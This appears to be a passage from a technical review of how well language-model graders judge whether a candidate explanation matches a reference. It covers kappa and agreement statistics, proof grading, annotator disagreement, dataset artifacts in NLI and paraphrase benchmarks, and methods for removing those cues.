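In medicine, *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extracted clinicians' reasons for a diagnosis from published case reports and used o4-mini to check whether a model's reasoning included each one. A physician reviewed 89 of these decisions, from 33 cases, and upheld 84 (94%). All five errors came from two cases, so the sample is less informative than 89 independent decisions would be. The physician also saw o4-mini's verdicts before judging them. People tend to go along with a plausible verdict, so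 agreement would probably have been lower if the physician had checked for each reason without seeing o4-mini's answer.

A grader and a person can reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, used graders to judge, without a reference answer, whether medical chatbots had left out information that a patient needed. When a grader and a clinician both called a response incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases, according to GPT-5 Mini's comparison of their reasons. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the grader listed missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. Comparing only verdicts would count this as a success. The same could happen when a grader returns a single "match" for a long explanation, which is a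 good argument for checking its decisions reason by reason.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high simply because one answer is common. If two people each accept 90% of explanations at random, they will agree on 82% of them without having read any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

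*MamaReason* (2026) gives a real table of counts. Two clinicians reviewed a model's reasoning in the same 35 cases. On one yes-or-no question about possible faults, they answered as follows:

| | Clinician 2: yes | Clinician 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: yes | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Clinician 1: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 35 |

The two experts agreed on 22 of 35 cases, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.629. One said yes in 15 cases and the other in 12. By chance, both would say yes in (15/35) × (12/35) of cases and both would say no in (20/35) × (23/35), for an expected agreement of 0.522. Kappa is therefore (0.629 − 0.522) / (1 − 0.522) = 0.22.

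The correction for chance can be much larger. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), two people rated a model's legal explanations on a three-point scale and agreed 83.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, presumably because most explanations got the same rating.

In the reconstructed counts for GPT-4o's grades of its own joke explanations, the grader and the human agreed that 69 elements were present and 23 were absent, with 4 disagreements in each direction. Kappa is about 0.80, which is high, but it depends on the mix of items as well as on the grader. If only 5% of candidates matched, as might happen when a policy is bad at a task, a grader with the same true and false positive rates would agree with people on 86% of items but have a kappa of only 0.35. A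 developer who plans to train on the grades should therefore ask for the false positive and false negative rates, since they carry over to a different mix of candidates more easily than accuracy or kappa does.

When the grades are points on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats grades that are close together as a smaller disagreement than grades that are far apart. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses this measure for explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a task. Two model graders and two people scored the explanations, and the study took the lower score from each pair. Weighted kappa between graders and people was 0.75 for the quality of the description and 0.86 for whether it got the task right. But it was 0.48 for whether the plan to validate the explanation was sound,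 and people also agreed less with each other on that question.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between graders and experts across ten studies. Raw agreement, reported in thirteen studies, ranged from 66% to 96%. The tasks varied a lot, so these figures are weak evidence about matching explanations to references in particular. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 for some graders of legal rationales, but warns that its sample of 30 documents is too small to make these values reliable.

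### When two graders agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so some teams compare one grader with another instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored a set of models with MetaJudge twice, once with Qwen-Plus as the grader and once with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two sets of scores had an R² of 0.983, so one grader's scores almost completely predicted the other's, with a root-mean-square error of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team argues that the scores agree because matching reasons is easy enough for a weaker model to do reliably.

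This supports using either grader to rank models. It is much weaker evidence that single verdicts are right, because each score averages about 4,370 decisions, one for each human reason in the benchmark. If the graders disagreed on 20% of those decisions, half in each direction, their averages would be identical and R² across models could be close to 1. The graders could also share a mistake, such as accepting vague reasons, which would raise both sets of scores without weakening the correlation. The team checked 93 cases by hand, but they checked only how GPT-5 had split the human comments, not the matches.

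*MathNet* (2026) shows that graders' average score can match the experts' even when individual graders are far off. Four graders and human experts scored solutions to 35 olympiad-style mathematics problems for correctness. For Claude Opus 4.5's solutions, the graders gave 72.2%, 41.6%, 31.4% and 38.7%. Their average of 46.0% is close to the experts' 46.8%, but one grader was 25 points too high and another was 15 points too low. For GPT-5's solutions, the graders averaged 87.1% against the experts' 76.8%. The graders ranked the solvers in roughly the same order as the experts did, which is useful for a leaderboard. But a GRPO update depends on the verdicts for one small group of outputs, where errors are much less likely to cancel.

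The problem was more direct in a study by DeLucia and colleagues, who measured graders by AUC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete response above a randomly chosen incomplete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one of their two datasets, HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had produced the "true" labels by checking responses against lists of points written by clinicians. Graders that used the same lists reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. On the other dataset, MedExpert, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, checklist graders scored 0.50 or 0.51. DeLucia and colleagues rightly discarded the high HealthBench figures as circular, though some of the drop on MedExpert may have come from its checklists, which a model had to write.

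### Short answers are easier

The largest body of evidence is on short answers, where matching the reference is nearly the same as being correct, provided the reference is right. To build VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 questions and paired each with one right and one wrong answer written by a model. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The best grader, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the labels on 95.9% of the 2,000 answers. Half the answers are right, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 0.92. Small models did far worse. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters agreed with 61.0% of the labels, and one with 1 billion agreed with 44.2%.

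References made a large difference here too. Without them, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other models lost between 5 and 19 points. Gemini's loss on the critiques was comparable, at 18 points.

Agreement falls as the answers become more like explanations. Qwen3-32B correctly graded 99.4% of answers to single-choice questions, but 90.4% of text answers that had to match the reference in meaning rather than exact wording. Llama-3.3-70B correctly graded 92.1% and 69.9%, respectively. These text answers are still short, and a paragraph of linked reasons gives a grader many more chances to make a mistake.

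Yan and colleagues also built a harder set. They ran five strong graders on about 1.45 million answers and looked for cases where the graders split three to two. People then labelled a sample of these, which left 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong. The best graders, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B (a model trained for this job), both agreed with the human labels on 87.9% of the answers. GPT-4o agreed on 72.6%, barely better than the 70.9% a grader would get by rejecting everything. Several models did worse than that, including Llama-3.3-70B at 54.7%.

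The hard set exaggerates how bad some graders are. The five graders that selected its items split three to two on each one, so at most three could be right, and the five could not have averaged more than 60% on their original verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B was one of them. The set is better evidence that errors concentrate in contested cases, and that a grader that averages 95% can still be close to useless on a group of answers. A policy in training may well produce more of those answers over time.

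*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 graders with people on 1,994 items, again scoring answers against references. Three people had annotated each item, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. The study classed 27 of the graders as human-level. Kappa with the annotators was 0.792 for GPT-4.1, 0.768 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.811 for an older Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So the choice of a strong grader hardly matters on this task, but on the 49 critiques, accuracy with a reference ranged from 73% to 94%.

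### Proofs and students' work

A proof is closer to an explanation, since it consists of linked steps and a result can have several good proofs. But people who grade proofs usually check whether the argument is valid and use the reference only as a guide.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The team then varied what they gave the model grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro had used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, listing the steps that earn points. The table gives the share of the model grader's scores that were within one point of the experts' score.

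| Grader's material | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 49.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| With reference solution | 65.3% | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| With marking scheme | 72.8% | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| With both | 76.5% | 73.2% | 66.4% |

The reference alone helped o3 and GPT-5 but not DeepSeek-R1, and the marking scheme helped all three much more. Without a reference or marking scheme, every grader in the study was too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. A marking scheme works roughly like a list of atomic reasons for an explanation, because it shows the grader which parts of the reference matter. Some of its advantage, however, comes from the experts having used the same schemes to produce the scores that the graders were trying to predict.

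*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit from turning reference solutions into rubrics. It tested graders on 90 solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and on solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads. The graders could reliably flag incorrect proofs but were poor at deciding how much partial credit to give. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader that gets both a reference solution and guidelines, but still relies on human experts for its main results.

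Of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the task closest to matching an explanation against a reference. The researchers made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in reference solutions to six olympiad problems. A grader with the reference could in principle find each error by comparing the two texts. Two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, and none of the 20 models agreed with the experts that well.

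The same two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and came within a point of each other on 85%, and the correlation between their marks was 0.89. A paper that reported only the correlation would make their agreement look much closer than one that reported only exact matches.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model's grading of student work with that of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants in a university course. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of the solution 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. On one later part of a problem, which built on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33.3% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but penalized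 it more harshly than the assistants did.

Sometimes the model also lowered a mark because the student's approach differed from the instructor's solution. In a proof course, that is an error. *QEDBENCH* (2026), for example, told its 48 human experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference. But a grader checking whether two explanations give the same reasons should reject a proof that takes a different route. Agreement figures from proof grading therefore can't be used to estimate matching accuracy, even when the grader sees a reference.

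### When people disagree with each other

If people disagree about an item, no grader can agree with all of them, and this limits the accuracy that a study can measure. Suppose two annotators each give the right label with probability a, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

A = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate people agree 90% of the time, each is right about 94.7% of the time, so a perfect grader scored against one of them would get 94.7%. For the clinicians in *MamaReason*, who agreed on 63% of cases, the same calculation gives about 75%. A grader with a measured accuracy of 75% on their question could therefore be perfect, and adding more cases labelled by one clinician wouldn't reveal it. Using the majority vote of three equally accurate clinicians would raise a perfect grader's score to about 85%.

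The formula also explains how a grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as several graders in *Judge's Verdict* did. A perfect grader would agree with each annotator 94.7% of the time, while the annotators agree with one another only 90% of the time. A grader can therefore exceed "human-level agreement". It can also reach that level without being highly accurate, if people often make mistakes on the task and the grader makes just as many.

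This calculation assumes that every item has one right label, but research on natural language inference suggests that some items don't. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected about 50 judgments for each of several hundred sentence pairs. On some pairs, the judgments clustered around two answers, and the split remained when they collected more judgments or showed people more context. For ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) gathered 100 labels for each of several thousand items. The models they tested did very well on items where people largely agreed, but little better than chance where people were divided.

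Entailment is part of what a matching grader has to judge, so the same disagreements should appear when people compare explanations. Another answer to the Oslo question might be: "January. The sun hardly rises above the rooftops then, so it gives little warmth." One careful reader might call this a match because it names the low sun as the cause. Another might reject it because it leaves out the actual mechanism, which is that the light spreads over more ground. Both judgments are reasonable. The readers disagree about how much of the reference an answer has to contain, and a clearer instruction could settle that. Other disagreements, such as whether two objections to a story are the same objection, are harder to remove.

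How a study combines its experts' judgments can greatly change the result. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is a lenient test, because when the experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer passes.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) treats disagreement between annotators on ambiguous questions as a sign that several answers are valid. It keeps all of those answers as references and rewards a model for covering as many as it can. A similar approach would work for testing graders. A study could record the share of people who accept each pair of explanations as a match, instead of labeling the pair "match" or "no match". If 12 of 20 people accepted a pair, a grader that gave it a probability of 0.6 would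 be exactly right, while one that gave it a probability of 1 would agree with the majority but be overconfident.

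## Can a grader score well without comparing the two texts?

If the non-matching candidates in a test set are shorter or vaguer than the matching ones, a grader can agree with people most of the time without using the reference. A high agreement rate on such a test set is weak evidence that the grader compares the two texts. Similarly, in natural language inference (NLI), a simple model could partly solve the largest datasets using only one of the two sentences.

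### How the label gets into one text

The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and were asked to write three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples. MultiNLI, a later dataset, used a similar procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres.

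In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, which treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with InferSent, a neural network. Neither classifier saw a premise, so in principle neither should have done much better than always choosing the most common label.

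| Test data | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

InferSent's MultiNLI figures are for the development data. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. On one of these, which a program had generated from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that saw both sentences. The largest gains over guessing the most common label came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written each hypothesis to fit a given label.

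The crowd workers' habits explain most of this. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the true hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them. Gururangan and colleagues found these patterns throughout the data. Workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" or "outdoors" to write true hypotheses, and added a purpose or an adjective to write neutral ones. For false ones, they often added a negation or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since in SNLI's sample entailment, two dogs in a field became animals outdoors.

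Length also helped predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. Single words or phrases could be extremely predictive. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.7% of the SNLI hypotheses containing the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 85.2% of those containing "video games". Each pair has the right label, so someone checking them one at a time would not have noticed the problem, which is only visible across thousands of pairs.

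### Paraphrase pairs

Paraphrase data can reveal the label without any text. Quora, a question-and-answer site, released about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) replaced every question with an ID number and trained a classifier on three counts: how often each of the two questions occurs in the dataset, and how many other questions are paired with both. The classifier was right 79.6% of the time on a test set where guessing gets 50%. A neural network that read the questions got 82.6%.

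The likely cause is the way Quora chose the pairs. Its original sample had too many duplicates, so it added pairs of related questions that weren't duplicates. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions occur only once or twice, which would make a rare question a sign of a non-duplicate pair. They couldn't confirm this, because Quora didn't publish every detail of its procedure.

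A model that reads the text can pick up the same bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the Quora pairs, then gave it about 518,000 pairs in which a question was matched with itself. All of these are duplicates by definition, but the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in the data, apparently because it had learned what rare questions look like.

Microsoft's paraphrase corpus has a different fault. The same counts scored 66.7% on it, barely above the 66.5% from always choosing the most common label. But *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) points out that the pairs in the corpus share so many words that models come to rely on the overlap.

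### What a partial-input baseline proves

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only part of the input. If it scores well, a grader could pass the test without comparing the two texts. The baseline's score doesn't show whether a particular model does this. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

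Researchers took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which made it an entailment. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary data with its faults left in, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples right.

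So RoBERTa did use the premise, but not equally well for every kind of label change. Its accuracy was at least 76% for five of the six kinds and only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment, which doesn't quite fit the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Liu and colleagues also found that cues still affected models that saw both sentences. RoBERTa was right on 98.9% of the SNLI examples whose telltale phrases pointed to the correct label, and on 75.8% of those whose phrases pointed to a wrong one.

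A low partial-input score doesn't prove that the data are clean either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The pair of words determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral. Neither word reveals the label alone, so every partial-input baseline fails, but a model that sees both words can get a perfect score without understanding either sentence.

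They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously missed. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said a boy was crying. The classifier used both texts but hardly compared them. It chose contradiction, apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras.

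### Hiding the reference from a grader

The same test works for graders. A developer takes pairs of references and candidates that people have labelled as matching or not, removes the references, and checks how well the candidates alone predict the labels.

There are two ways to test this. Training a small classifier on features such as length, tone and amount of detail, as in the NLI studies, shows which cues the data contain. The other way is to give an ordinary grader only the candidate and ask for a verdict. A poor result doesn't rule out cues, because nobody trained the grader to find them, and a good result may come from the grader's own knowledge. Qwen3-32B, for example, still graded most of VerifyBench's short answers correctly without references, presumably in large part because it could work out the answers itself.

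Without the reference, a grader could still reject two of the Oslo candidates, the empty text and the reversal, as bad explanations. It couldn't choose between the paraphrase and the short-days explanation, because both are sound. The grader needs the reference only when a non-matching candidate is a good explanation that gives a different reason. If all the non-matching candidates in a test set were empty or absurd, the test would mostly measure whether the grader recognises a bad explanation.

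Some tasks do need the second text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models judge whether claims were faithful to source documents, with and without seeing the documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a model flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing gets 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. In another dataset, a system had answered that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Given the passages, it noticed that one of them stated a price range.

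#### An example with counts

Suppose a developer has 100 matching candidates, which a strong model wrote by rewording the references, and 100 non-matching ones, which are failed answers from a small model. The small model tends to write less:

| | Over 30 words | 30 words or fewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| No match | 14 | 86 | 100 |

A rule that accepts every candidate over 30 words and rejects the rest is right in 84 + 86 = 170 of 200 cases, or 85%, without using the references.

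To balance the set, the developer could delete pairs until each length has as many matches as non-matches. This would leave 60 pairs, with 14 of each kind among the long candidates and 16 of each among the short ones. The rule would then score 50%, but the developer would lose 70% of the data. Alternatively, the developer could add 70 long non-matching candidates and 70 short matching ones. The rule would then be right on 170 of 340 pairs, which is also 50%.

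Length may not be the only cue, so the developer should train a new classifier on the balanced set, with tone and detail as features too. If it gets 180 of the 340 right on pairs it wasn't trained on, its accuracy is close to chance, at 53% with a 95% interval of about 48% to 58%. On the 60-pair set, a score of 32 (also 53%) would have an interval of about 41% to 65%, which is too wide to rule out a fairly strong cue.

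A grader that agreed with people on 180 of the original 200 pairs, or 90%, may have been right on all 170 pairs where length pointed to the correct label and on only 10 of the other 30. Its 20 errors could have been accepting 9 of the 14 long non-matching candidates and rejecting 11 of the 16 short matching ones. If it makes errors at the same rates on the 340 balanced pairs, its accuracy drops to about 67%. A grader that compared the texts would stay near 90%.

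The lower figure is probably more relevant to training because a single policy writes all the candidates in a GRPO group, which largely removes the differences between a strong and a weak writer. This grader's false positive rate was 9% on the original pairs, but it would be 64% (9 out of 14) if the policy always wrote more than 30 words.

### Tests on graders and reward models

Recent studies have found cues like these in benchmarks for graders. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a classifier on response length alone, using eight benchmarks where a grader picks the better of two responses. It predicted the human choice 96% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 80% of the time on LLMBar, but only 52% of the time on JudgeBench, where chance is 50%.

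Graders didn't exploit a length cue in LLMBar. Its adversarial questions pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better, and the better answer is usually shorter, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would do well. But the 50 language models that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even when results were averaged over both orders of the answers. The worse answers' appearance misled the models, so the length cue made them look worse than they would on balanced data.

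In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether true and false benchmark answers could be told apart without the question, using only six features of the answer's wording, including length, negations and hedges. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, these features separated true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most, which is partly legitimate, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no". The fault in HaluEval QA is much cruder, because its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. On those examples, a score based on the six features ranked a random true answer above a random false one 97% of the time.

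Other studies removed part of the input from ordinary reward models. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% when the input included the problem and 66.1% when it didn't. A single solution with no selection was right 64.4% of the time, so most of the reward model's modest benefit remained without the problem. This may be because solutions often restate the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response did about as well on RewardBench as those trained on full responses.

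But reward models' scores do depend on the question. Xu and colleagues found that scores changed more when they supplied the wrong problem than when they supplied none, and most when they altered the numbers in the right one. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) also scored responses under the wrong prompts, and the scores of two Skywork reward models dropped by more than three standard deviations. A reward model can evidently detect a mismatch and still rank solutions well when it has nothing to compare them with.

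No test found so far covers pairs of reference and candidate explanations. The closest study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), had three language models grade 15 essay answers to three questions from a mock Thai bar exam, with and without the official answers. Without them, agreement between the models fell from 0.77 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two graders. The official answers clearly affected the grades, but the study measured whether the models agreed with each other, and graders that relied on the same shortcut would agree too. The sample is also small. For explanations, it is unknown how much of the agreement between graders and people would remain after balancing.

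### Removing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing cues across labels rather than deleting the examples whose labels can be guessed without comparing the two texts. They warn that deletion can create new cues. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

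Liu and colleagues measured what deletion costs. They searched SNLI's training data for phrases that occurred mostly with one label and removed every example that contained one, a method known as down-sampling. With a cut-off of 80%, about two-thirds of the examples remained. They then trained an NLI model called ESIM on the rest:

| Training data | All test examples | Cue points to the right label | Cue points to a wrong label |
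|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| Random two-thirds | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| Two-thirds without strong cues | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |

The gap between the last two columns shrank from 29 points to 21, mostly because the model did worse on the easy examples. It gained less than three points on the hard ones. With a cut-off of 50%, only 4% of the data remained, and overall accuracy fell to 65.3%.

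Zhang and colleagues keep all the examples and change their weights. In the example above, 84 of the 98 long candidates match and 14 don't. Giving each match a weight of 98/84 = 1.17 and each non-match a weight of 98/14 = 7 makes the two groups count equally, so the length rule is again right half the time. But the result then depends heavily on a few examples. One mislabelled long non-match would count as much as six correctly labelled long matches.

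Other methods change how the model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis alone, while the model learns representations that make this classifier fail. In product-of-experts training, developers first train a model on the hypothesis alone. They then multiply its probabilities by those of the main model during training, so that the main model gains little from learning to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. After training, they use only the main model.

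Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that this training reduced the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0% and barely changed its accuracy on SNLI (from 89.3% to 89.1%). Despite the method's name, the paper's formula reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. An example on which the hypothesis-only model is 95% confident gets a little over a quarter of the weight of one on which it is 40% confident.

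It's hard to tell whether the lower agreement is an improvement. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, but Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If 45.8% is correct, the new model agrees with it about as often as it should. If 57.7% is correct, both models agree with it too rarely for the comparison to be very informative. Mathew also says the experiment used to choose the debiasing strength was simulated.

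The pruning method of Namjoo and colleagues is better supported. Their program repeatedly removes the TruthfulQA pair that most reinforces the six cues and retrains the classifier, until the classifier can barely separate true answers from false ones. It then puts back any pair that doesn't raise the classifier's score above a set limit. This reduced the benchmark from 790 pairs to 476 and the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Accuracy was still 69.2% on 476 randomly chosen pairs.

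They also wrote 131 new questions whose false answers had the wording typical of true ones, and used them to test nine classifiers built on language models. Five did significantly better after training on the pruned set than on the full one. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B went from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing, so pruning had reduced but not eliminated its reliance on wording. None of the nine changed significantly on ordinary questions. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned set is balanced only for the six features they chose.

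*DynaCF* (2026) describes a test for reward models that rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, length and tone while keeping the content. The test then measures how much the response's score lead over the rejected one changes and whether the preference flips. It would also suit a matching grader, because the grader's verdict shouldn't change when a candidate gives the same reasons in plainer words.

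For a new test set, developers can avoid most of this work by using every candidate twice, once with a reference it matches and once with one it doesn't. A rule based only on the candidate then can't do better than 50%. Both references should answer the same question, or the grader could spot the wrong one from its topic.

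## Which differences in meaning do graders miss?

Pairing each candidate with two references prevents a grader from relying on cues in the candidate alone, but the grader could still accept any candidate that shares many words with the reference. This shortcut often works, because texts with the same words usually mean similar things. To test whether a model depends on it, researchers build pairs on which the shortcut fails, such as the Oslo reversal, which uses exactly the reference's words.

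### Three older tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three such shortcuts in NLI models. Each one leads a model to answer "entailment" when it shouldn't:

| Shortcut | What the model assumes the premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
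| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete clause inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples made from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer on only half of them. In 2019, the language model BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI after training on it, but it answered "entailment" on nearly every HANS example and got every pair that swapped subject and object wrong. The training data did little to discourage the overlap shortcut, which gives the right answer on 2,158 of the MultiNLI examples where it applies and the wrong answer on 261, an accuracy of 89%. Linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they made mistakes about equally often on both halves, so they probably weren't using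 the shortcuts.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) did something similar for paraphrases in *PAWS*. One of their examples pairs flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. A program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence, and a language model removed unnatural results. To get enough true paraphrases, the team also translated sentences into German and back. Five people then judged each pair. A BERT model trained on the Quora question pairs scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the model's PAWS score to 85%.

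For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for a model's mistakes. Each writer received a passage and a label, and wrote hypotheses to fit the label until the model got one wrong or the writer ran out of tries. Other people then checked the label. One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis said that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labeled it an entailment. After each of three rounds, the team trained a stronger model on the new examples, and writers in the next round tried to fool that model. RoBERTa, trained on the data from all three rounds, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the test sets from rounds one, two and three, where guessing gets 33%, compared with 92.6% on SNLI.

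### How newer models do

Those scores are seven years old. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran three recent models on two of the tests. Jev is a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text.

| Model | Adversarial NLI | PAWS (Wikipedia sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% | 83.6% |
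| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.9% | 74.1% |

The models saw no worked examples and had to answer without reasoning first. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, Jev scored 81.4%, 74.0% and 67.7%, well above RoBERTa's results in 2019. Models no longer accept nearly every pair with the same words, as BERT did, but the better two still get about one PAWS pair in six wrong. Individual people agree with the majority on that test about 95% of the time or more. A larger model that can reason before it answers would probably do better. But these tests have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the items in training.

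The HANS results are harder to update, because the recent scores are for small models. BERT trained on MultiNLI still gets only 52% in *UNMASK* (2026), and about 10% on the overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. Gemma 3 1B also gets 52%, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Guessing gets 50%. Developers are unlikely to use either model as a grader, so we can't infer much from these results about the graders they do use.

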